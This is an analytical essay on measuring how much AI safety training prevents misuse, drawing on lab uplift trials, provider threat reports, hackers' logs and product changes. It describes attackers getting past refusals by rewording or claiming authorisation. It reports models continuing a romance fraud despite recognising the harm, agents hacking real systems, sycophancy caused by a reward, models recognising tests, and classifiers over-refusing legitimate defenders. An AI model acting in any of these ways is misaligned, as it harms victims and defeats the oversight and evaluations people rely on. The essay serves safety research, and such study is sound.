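*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on biology, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group and prevented both groups from asking outsiders for help.

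The five tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were low-risk and the tasks did not form a complete process. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

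Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The interval for the difference between the rates is about −10 to +7 percentage points.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

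| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The AI group's clearest advantage was in growing cells, where it also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added afterwards, they fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Most plausibly, AI helped a little and the trial was too small to confirm it.

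Most experts had expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, including virologists and biosecurity specialists, to predict the main result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. So some of the failure came from a low *a*, which better models could raise.

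Uplift was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The two studies used different people and problems, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a large gain on written and coding problems evidently does not guarantee a similar gain in the lab.

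### Which safeguards the laboratory models had

Hong and colleagues report that the models in their trial ran without safety classifiers. Turning off classifiers does not by itself remove a model's safety training. Parry and colleagues add that some of the relevant models had their biosecurity safeguards removed for the experiment, which could mean the classifiers or the safety training. Participants in the AI group therefore used either only safety-trained models or a mixture of safety-trained and helpful-only ones, and they could switch between models at will.

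The trial cannot measure the effect of safety training, because no group used the same models with a different amount of it. We may still be able to use it to estimate roughly how much a model without safety training would have helped. The tasks used low-risk cells and a harmless virus, so the models had little reason to refuse, and Hong and colleagues describe difficulties with wrong sequences and reagents rather than refusals. If refusals were rare, the AI group received about as much help as models without safety training would have given.

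In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Participants could use models from several companies, so a refusal from one would not necessarily have stopped them. Safety training apparently withheld little from people asking this kind of question. However, the finding relies on participants' own reports and does not cover openly malicious requests, which models refuse more often.

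### Developers' trials with helpful-only models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model helped people draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 contractors, who worked for up to two days. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic says it used the internet as the baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative to Claude.

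Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list the results as 2.53 times uplift for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. These ratios compare using a model without safety training to using ordinary tools. They suggest an upper limit on how much help safety training could have withheld from these participants, but Anthropic would have needed another group using the released Claude to measure how much it did withhold.

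One serious mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan, so a score 2.53 times as high does not mean a plan is 2.53 times as likely to work. With 8 to 10 people in a group, one unusually able planner could also change the ratio noticeably.

Even the upper bound is uncertain, because helpful-only versions are not always the most capable. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 reports that the final models outscored the helpful-only versions on one long virology task, which the models did without human participants. In a trial with people, a weaker helpful-only version would make safety training look less valuable than it is.

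Anthropic ran something close to the ideal trial in 2024. Gupta and colleagues list it as a three-group trial with 30 experts that used both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions of Claude 3, so the third group presumably had no model. Anthropic found no significant uplift. But with 10 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations of individual scores. The trial could easily have missed a smaller but still important effect of safety training.

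Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial for Amazon, with 527 participants who had limited scientific training. Each wrote a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plan for an imaginary attacker. The trial's three groups differed from the ideal three. One group worked without the model, another had it from the start, and the last wrote a plan without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

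In every category, experts rated at least 19% of the model-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction, but only the radiological plans improved enough on plans written with a search engine to meet Amazon's standard for material uplift. That standard required a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the grading scale.

Amazon then added adversarial examples to the model's training and updated its content filter. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is the closest any of these developers has come to showing that a change in safety training reduces what people can do. However, Amazon changed the training and the filter together, so the tests can't separate their effects. Gupta and colleagues also give no scores for the repeat tests, so it's unclear whether uplift fell a lot or only just enough.

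More recent trials have moved from novices to experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that biologists with the model did 1.97 times as well on a virology task as those with only the internet. *RSP Evaluations*, an independent summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, gives the average number of critical failures in the participants' virology protocols:

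| Model available to participants | Critical failures per protocol |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

No participant produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by AI help and likely to succeed. The newer Opus model did worse than the older one, so a difference of one failure may be due to chance. These scores compare successive models' abilities and do not isolate the effect of safety training on any of them.

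In a July 2026 test without human participants, Anthropic compared how well two versions of Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained version refused, and the helpful-only version was far from able to run a campaign on its own, so the refusals withheld little help that would have worked.

### Assigning people to models with different post-training

Persuasion research shows that a large trial can compare different kinds of post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people, using 19 models and 707 political issues. They gave some models extra post-training to make them more persuasive. In one method, a second model predicted how persuasive each of several draft replies would be, and the participant saw the reply predicted to be most persuasive.

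Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to the prompt increased it by up to 27%. These are relative increases in how far a conversation moved people's opinions, not percentage points. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models and found that the methods that increased persuasion tended to make the claims less accurate.

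The 51% is not an estimate of what safety training prevents, because this training aimed to make models more persuasive. But researchers could use the same design to study safety training by assigning people to helpful-only and safety-trained versions of one model. A trial this large is practical because a conversation takes minutes and participants can report their opinions immediately afterwards. The loss of accuracy also points to a problem with the misuse formula, where *a* counts only accurate answers. False claims can persuade people too, so for this kind of misuse *a* should be the share of answers that have the intended effect.

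### Volunteers and real attackers

Trial participants differ from attackers most obviously in their motives. Hong and colleagues paid people by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and forbade them to study outside the sessions. Amazon asked its participants to imagine being an attacker with a given profile, but that doesn't give them the attacker's motive. Someone who wanted to cause harm might work for months and recruit others. That person might get more out of a model without safety training than a trial participant would, in which case the trial understates what safety training prevents. But they would also try harder to get round a safety-trained model's refusals, which makes the trial overstate it.

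Volunteers may also use AI badly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for such tests, that participants often use AI less than researchers expect. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. A co-author of that trial, writing for METR (2026), warns that trials may underestimate models for this reason, and because outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

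The tasks are also substitutes. A written plan leaves out the laboratory work, and the laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. No ethical trial can include the attack itself. Researchers also assign the task, so a trial cannot measure how many people would attempt it unprompted, a number that affects N and *p* in the misuse formula.

Developers release new models faster than researchers can complete trials. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the laboratory tasks than the mid-2025 models did. The null result is therefore weak evidence about current models.

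METR adds that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. A helpful-only group might therefore cost much less than a separate trial, although it would need its own participants and a developer willing to provide the model.

### What a null result can rule out

A null result rules out effects larger than the top of its uncertainty interval, which in the laboratory trial was a gain of about 7 percentage points. The 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts is therefore very unlikely, as is the 22-point gain that Hong and colleagues assumed when they chose the trial's size.

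The result does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would still fall within the interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 320 people in each group, or about 960 for the ideal three-group trial. The difference between a safety-trained model and an untreated one may be smaller than this, and detecting it would then take even more people.

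The implications of a null result for safety training depend on which model participants used. If they used a released model, they may have gained nothing because it refused or lacked the relevant knowledge, and a version without safety training might have helped them a great deal. If they used a helpful-only model, the upper end of the interval also limits what safety training could have prevented for similar people on similar tasks. If refusals were rare in the laboratory trial, safety training in mid-2025 could have stopped at most about 7 in every 100 novices like the participants from completing the core tasks. This limit does not apply to trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and may need help with only one difficult step.

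## Records from deployed AI services

Unlike volunteers in a trial, people who use a deployed AI service choose their own tasks, and a few try to use it for crimes. The service's records are therefore the best evidence about N, the number of harmful requests people make, and c1, the share of those requests that a safety-trained model answers in real use. The records contain no direct evidence about c0, the share that the same model would answer without safety training, because they don't cover any use of that version.

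### What a provider can count

A provider that stores its users' conversations can count harmful requests, refusals, harmful answers, and banned accounts. Outsiders see only the totals it chooses to publish and any logs that attackers leave behind.

Even the provider has to estimate most of these numbers. People can't read every conversation on a large service, so an automatic classifier flags the ones that seem harmful. When harmful requests are rare, most of what it flags may be harmless. Suppose 100 requests in every million are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. A provider that published this total of about 1,090 as its count of harmful requests would overstate the true number about elevenfold.

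Harmful answers that got through are even harder to count. A request that looks innocent enough to get past the model is likely to get past the classifier too, so the count will be too low by an unknown amount. Some conversations are also never stored, so nobody can examine them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for virologists that hid its requests by using a service with zero data retention.

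Banned accounts are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Harmful use is unlikely to have grown eightfold in that time. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, and resellers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around that rule. Users appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000.

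Its reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material are closer to a count of harm, but they don't measure the effect of safety training. Of 15,079 reports in the same six months, 12,614 came from software that matches uploaded files against known images, and it would have found the same files whatever the model had been trained to refuse.

Independent researchers are starting to get some access. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. The pilot covers how people use Claude in general, but similar access could let outsiders check a provider's counts of misuse.

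### How common harmful requests are

No available figure covers all the harmful requests on a major service. The broadest rates come from two research collections of conversations with free public chatbots. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of a million conversations. In WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, at least one of two classifiers marked about 10% of users' messages as toxic. Both rates are probably much higher than they would be on an ordinary paid service, because people could use these chatbots without registering. Much of the flagged material was sexual, and only a small part of it would have helped anyone commit a serious crime.

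Large providers have published narrower figures, mostly about users at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* summarises an Anthropic analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations, which looked for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions.

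| Service | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations flagged by a moderation tool | about 5% |
| WildChat | Users' messages marked toxic | about 10% |
| ChatGPT | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Claude | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | about 0.08% (1 in 1,300) |
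| Claude | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's actions | about 0.02% (1 in 6,000) |

Even a rate of 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT that month. This figure is a rough value for V, the number of vulnerable users in the formula for harm to users. It is not a count of people the model harmed, because many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT. The Claude figures likewise measure the potential for harm, not confirmed harm. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which could reflect a change in the model, in its users or in what they talk about.

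### Anthropic's threat report of September 2026

Provider threat reports give detailed cases instead of rates. Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, fraud and biological research. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical, so readers can't calculate an average from them.

Anthropic tried to measure three aspects of uplift in the hacking cases. It defined uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it.

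| Aspect | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed | One criminal group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
| Scale | One hacker attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days |
| Depth | A group searching network equipment for unknown flaws found more than a dozen possible ones in a month |

These figures show what attackers did with Claude, but measuring uplift also requires knowing what they would have done without it. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but this is an informed opinion, not a comparison with similar attackers who lacked AI. It also notes that none of the attacks depended on a wholly new technique, which makes it plausible that AI mainly reduced the labour involved. As in the trials, even a perfect measurement of uplift from the released Claude would not isolate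 the effect of its safety training.

The cases are more informative about what happens when Claude refuses. A Russian-speaking operator was using Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. He wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them, and Claude refused. The refusal may have protected those people, but the operator switched to anonymous sources and continued producing propaganda.

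Another operator, a Chinese company, ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as about 4,700 different people, sending about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like ordinary roleplay and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few exchanges, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway.

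Users sometimes take a refused request to another model. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform for virologists that had sent the request then began sending biology questions to more permissive models. Its developers wrote an automatic test that failed if Claude received a prompt it would normally reject. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

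A successful request also doesn't always lead to harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic examined drew little response from real readers. The Central African propaganda, by contrast, had a daily radio audience. These two operations could have the same compliance rate in the misuse formula but very different values of *p*, the chance that an answer leads to harm. Anthropic had to rely on outside reporting to estimate *p*, because its own records end when the text leaves Claude.

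### Why the report has almost no Fable cases

Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The newer models' safeguards may have kept criminals away, but there are other possible explanations.

Restricted access better explains the low count of Mythos misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available at launch only to a small number of trusted partners. A low count of Mythos misuse therefore can't show that safeguards work. One criminal in the September report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and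 all failed.

Fable was available for only about 65 of the 274 days from December to August. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, withdrew it on June 12 when the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on July 1. Several of the cases date from the spring, before Fable was released. It may also have had few users, since the blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, mentions a relatively low adoption rate. A model with a short history can still appear in the report, though. Opus 5, which Anthropic was testing in July, appears in one of the biology cases, where a reseller's customer drafted a grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.

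Anthropic's handling of blocked requests may also affect the count. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the service sends it to Opus 4.8. A criminal who started on Fable could therefore be recorded as an Opus user. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened in any of the cases.

Some misuse of Fable may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has made this less likely by requiring that customer data for Fable be kept for 30 days, so that investigators can search it. But Zvi doubts that Anthropic would reliably notice a problem, because its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of an evaluation. Three of those runs led to attacks on real websites, which Anthropic found only in a later review.

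There is some direct evidence that the safeguards had an effect. A researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu in mammals did all of the work with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to the biology classifiers on its stronger models, and estimates that the two weaker models provided mainly clerical help. Safeguards therefore probably explain part of the difference between Fable and the older models. But classifiers are separate from the model itself, so even if they explained the whole difference, we would learn very little from the report about what Fable's safety training prevented.

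### What hackers' own logs show

In June 2026 outsiders got an unusually complete record of one criminal's use of closed models. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a working directory recovered from a hacked server, where the attacker had been running Anthropic's Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's Codex. Both are agents that write and run programs. He had stolen the Claude installation from a software developer. The directory held more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

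The two models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were not the newest available, but both had been through safety training. Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one. The attacker described his work as an authorised security test, and he reworded blocked requests in softer terms and tried again. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from stolen data, which an authorised tester would have no reason to do. He eventually got a list of suggestions, though the logs contain no proof that he profited.

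There were about ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, so at most about 1% of the sessions contained a block. A model that never refused would have removed very few obstacles for this man, although safety training may still have made him put some effort into choosing his words. The 1% isn't a refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests.

Cisco Talos, a security research group, found much the same in a larger collection of logs that attackers had left exposed. Most of these attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques, often by claiming to own the systems they were targeting. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers mostly used closed models. One attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and that model completed the task.

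Refusals did slow down another attacker in the collection, though they didn't stop him outright. He was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The AI model objected only after it had delivered the basic tool, but it then kept objecting, and he lacked the skill to fix the tool himself. Clymer and colleagues' risk model includes this kind of delay.

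Both collections probably make safety training look weaker than it is. Researchers find logs on the machines of people who kept going long enough to attack someone, so a person who gave up after one refusal would not appear in them. The logs are good evidence that closed models help some criminals, but a poor basis for estimating what share of would-be criminals the models turn away.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws a different lesson from the OALABS case. Criminal hacking and authorised testing can involve identical requests, so no model can distinguish them without information about who the user is. On this view, better safety training would have stopped the attacker only if it also stopped the professionals he was imitating.

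### Changes to live products

Changes to a live product are rough experiments on real users, but the provider usually changes several things at once, and no users stay on the old version for comparison.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery is the clearest case of post-training adding a harm. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

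OpenAI published no count of people harmed or even of flattering answers. Its pre-release tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. This round of training probably raised one term in the formula for harm to users, the chance that a vulnerable person came to harm, but nobody knows by how much.

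OpenAI measured more when it tried to reduce a harm. On October 3, 2025, it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. It reported the results on October 27.

| Subject | Fall in unsatisfactory answers, live traffic | Satisfactory answers in difficult tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% |

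An unsatisfactory answer is one that didn't fully meet OpenAI's own standards for the situation, which is far less serious than a suicide. OpenAI also reported the fall in live traffic without the starting rate, and a 65% fall from one answer in five would matter far more than the same fall from one in a thousand. Around the same time, OpenAI added links to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks and parental controls, and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. The figures for live answers probably reflect the new training and some of that rerouting, but any change in what happened to users would have many possible causes.

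At the end of December 2025, people on the social network X began using Grok, xAI's assistant, in large numbers to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days ending January 8, 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and announced on January 14 that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes.

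Outsiders could count these images because Grok posted them in public, and making the image was itself the harm, whatever the user did next. But the campaign group's count stops before the restrictions, so it has no comparable figure for the period after them. When Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves, it made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 near the end of the month. The blocks evidently had gaps, though the reporters used their own prompts in a private chat, which is not a sample of public use.

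Several other things could have reduced the number of images on X that month. Regulators opened investigations, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and a craze that began around New Year may have been fading anyway. A paywall and a block on certain edits are external safeguards, so even isolating their effect would not have shown what retraining the model could do.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a faulty setting disabled Anthropic's biology classifiers for about 50,000 contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. When Anthropic discovered this, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the 133 million exchanges for dangerous biology. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

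If the search missed nothing, the 95% upper limit on the share of contractors who attempted serious biological misuse is about 1 in 17,000. A classifier can't prevent much harm in a group that so rarely attempts it. But paid contractors with known identities are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, and the setting turned off classifiers but left safety training in place.

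### Defenders whom safeguards refuse

People who protect computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. For example, OALABS Research received several policy-violation notices from Claude while building a program to analyse a hacker's logs.

The best-known example followed the OpenAI evaluation whose agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the incident on July 21. Hugging Face's monitoring had caught the intrusion, but its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first submitted large numbers of real attack commands to models behind commercial services, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging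 Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026) argues that the incident reverses the usual case for closed models. A closed model carried out the attack, guardrails stopped other closed models from helping the defenders, and an open model helped them. Ng would keep refusals for clearly criminal or dangerous requests, but wants developers to put more effort into responsible use than into making models safe.

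The episode supports part of this argument. Safeguards blocked legitimate work during a real emergency, and a company without the staff or hardware to run GLM-5.2 might have been stuck. But the refusals affected the investigation, not the detection of the attack, and Hugging Face still finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It hasn't published how much time the refusals cost. The attack also doesn't show that guardrails fail to restrain closed models, because OpenAI had deliberately relaxed them for the evaluation.

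The refusals also seem to have been mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart among the uses that Fable's classifiers are not meant to block. It expected some false alarms because it had set the classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless. After Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted ordinary coding work more often than before. It later adjusted its biology classifiers so that many fewer harmless requests trigger them. It has not published false-alarm rates from before and after either change.

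Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 exchanges from a security competition in which student teams asked models for help while defending systems against professional hackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
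| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

A request containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" was 2.72 times as likely to be refused as one without them. Hugging Face's logs were full of real attack commands, which may explain why the company had trouble with a task that went smoothly for the students.

Campbell also found that stating one's authorisation made refusals more likely. When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Yet the attackers in the Talos and OALABS logs got help by claiming such authorisation. The models and tasks were different, and the attackers could keep rewording a request until it worked, while a student under attack has less time. Together, the findings suggest that current safeguards respond to how a request is worded and do little to establish who is making it. Campbell recommends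 that services verify authorisation separately instead of relying on users' prompts. Anthropic likewise plans to keep blocking riskier security work on Fable until it can limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

An estimate of net benefit should subtract the damage that refused defenders could have averted. That damage depends on how many of them find a substitute in time, as Hugging Face did, and on how much harm the delay causes. Nobody has measured either across many incidents, so the 12.2% can't yet be converted into an estimate of harm.

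### Why test results may not match live use

OpenAI's October figures allow a rare comparison between test results and live traffic. In the tests on psychosis and mania, unsatisfactory answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, but the reduction in live traffic was only 65%. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were similar, at 61% in the tests and 65% in live traffic. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were difficult, and there is no reason to expect the same proportional improvement in a different mix.

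Tests also tend to use short exchanges with an obvious purpose. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The attackers in the Talos logs spread a task over several sessions or described it in neutral words. A model can do well on a list of openly malicious requests and still help attackers like these, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests.

The product people use may not run the model that researchers tested. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that the ChatGPT app behaved more safely than the model it tested through OpenAI's API. But the app ran a different model, usually weaker and sometimes stronger, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the app's extra protections or from the model itself. Meta's assistant blocked harmful requests before its model could respond, so testing the model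 alone would have understated how well the product protects people.

Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Anthropic's 2025 automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 13% of transcripts included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising tests, the model's behaviour got worse in some cases.

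If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will overstate the benefit of safety training. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests in live use but only 2% when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of all tests. Its measured compliance rate is 6%. A helpful-only model that answers everything would score 100%, so the test overstates the fall in compliance by 4 percentage points. This error is small for ordinary misuse, where the fall is large, but it matters more for harmful actions by agents, which may be so rare that an error of this size would hide most of them.

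Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its safety assessments. Zvi replied that this awareness could undermine them a good deal, most of all if the model were dangerous, because a dangerous model would have the strongest reason to behave well under observation.

Providers could avoid several of these problems by replaying real requests, much as Yuan and colleagues did with ChatGPT prompts. A provider could privately give a helpful-only model a sample of the harmful requests that its released model received, with the same filters running, and compare the answers. This would measure c0 and c1 on requests that people actually made, so the prompts would look real to the model. It would not capture what users did next, since someone who got an answer from the helpful-only model would have asked different follow-up questions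 from someone who was refused. It would also leave out people who never asked because they expected a refusal.

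## Incidents after open-weight releases

An open-weight release is the closest thing to giving the public a model without safety training. Once the weights are available, someone can remove the model's refusals and share the modified copy, which anyone can then download and run without a provider monitoring its use. If safety training prevents a great deal of harm, harm should rise after such a release, because the training no longer restrains people who are willing to switch to a modified copy.

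The rise in incidents would be an imperfect estimate of what safety training prevents. It would be too small in one respect, because many people use the original version, whose refusals still deter some of them. It would be too large in two others. First, an open-weight release also removes external safeguards, whereas a company running a helpful-only model on its own servers could still watch for crimes and close accounts. Second, some of the harm would come from unaltered copies, where safety training had failed to prevent it.

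### What a study would need

Researchers would need a release date, a count of harms from before and after it, a comparison trend that shows how many harms to expect without the release, and a way to tell which model people used. With the first three they could estimate

harm due to the release = harms observed after it − harms expected without it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious break-ins have been rising by 5 a month and reach 100 in the month of release. If that trend continued, there would be 130 six months later. If investigators count 160 instead, the release appears to have added 30. But chance alone can move a monthly count of 130 by about 22 in either direction, so if a release added 15 break-ins a month, the increase would be hard to detect in any single month.

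Ideally, the researchers would also track a harm that the model can't affect but that is reported through the same channels. For break-ins, that might be data on lost laptops, which companies often have to report under the same laws. If the two counts rise together, reporting has probably changed.

AI releases are rarely far enough apart to separate their effects. CAISI dates the release of GLM-5.2's weights to June 16, 2026. GLM-5.3's weights followed at the end of August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, another strong Chinese model, was due in early November. New closed models also kept arriving. Criminals need time to adopt a model, so a rise in incidents in October could result from a release in June.

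Identifying the model is harder still. Investigators can identify it from a provider's account records, files on the attacker's machine or a confession, and only hosted models leave account records. Suppose criminals carry out 20 attacks with closed models and 20 with open-weight models, and investigators identify the model in half of the closed-model attacks and 5% of the open-weight ones. The public record would then show ten attacks with closed models and one with an open-weight model.

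### The release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best-documented test case so far. When Z.ai announced the model on August 14, it held back the weights and gave access only to selected security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking, and that requirement has no end date. Baptista and Chen report in a Reuters story that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model.

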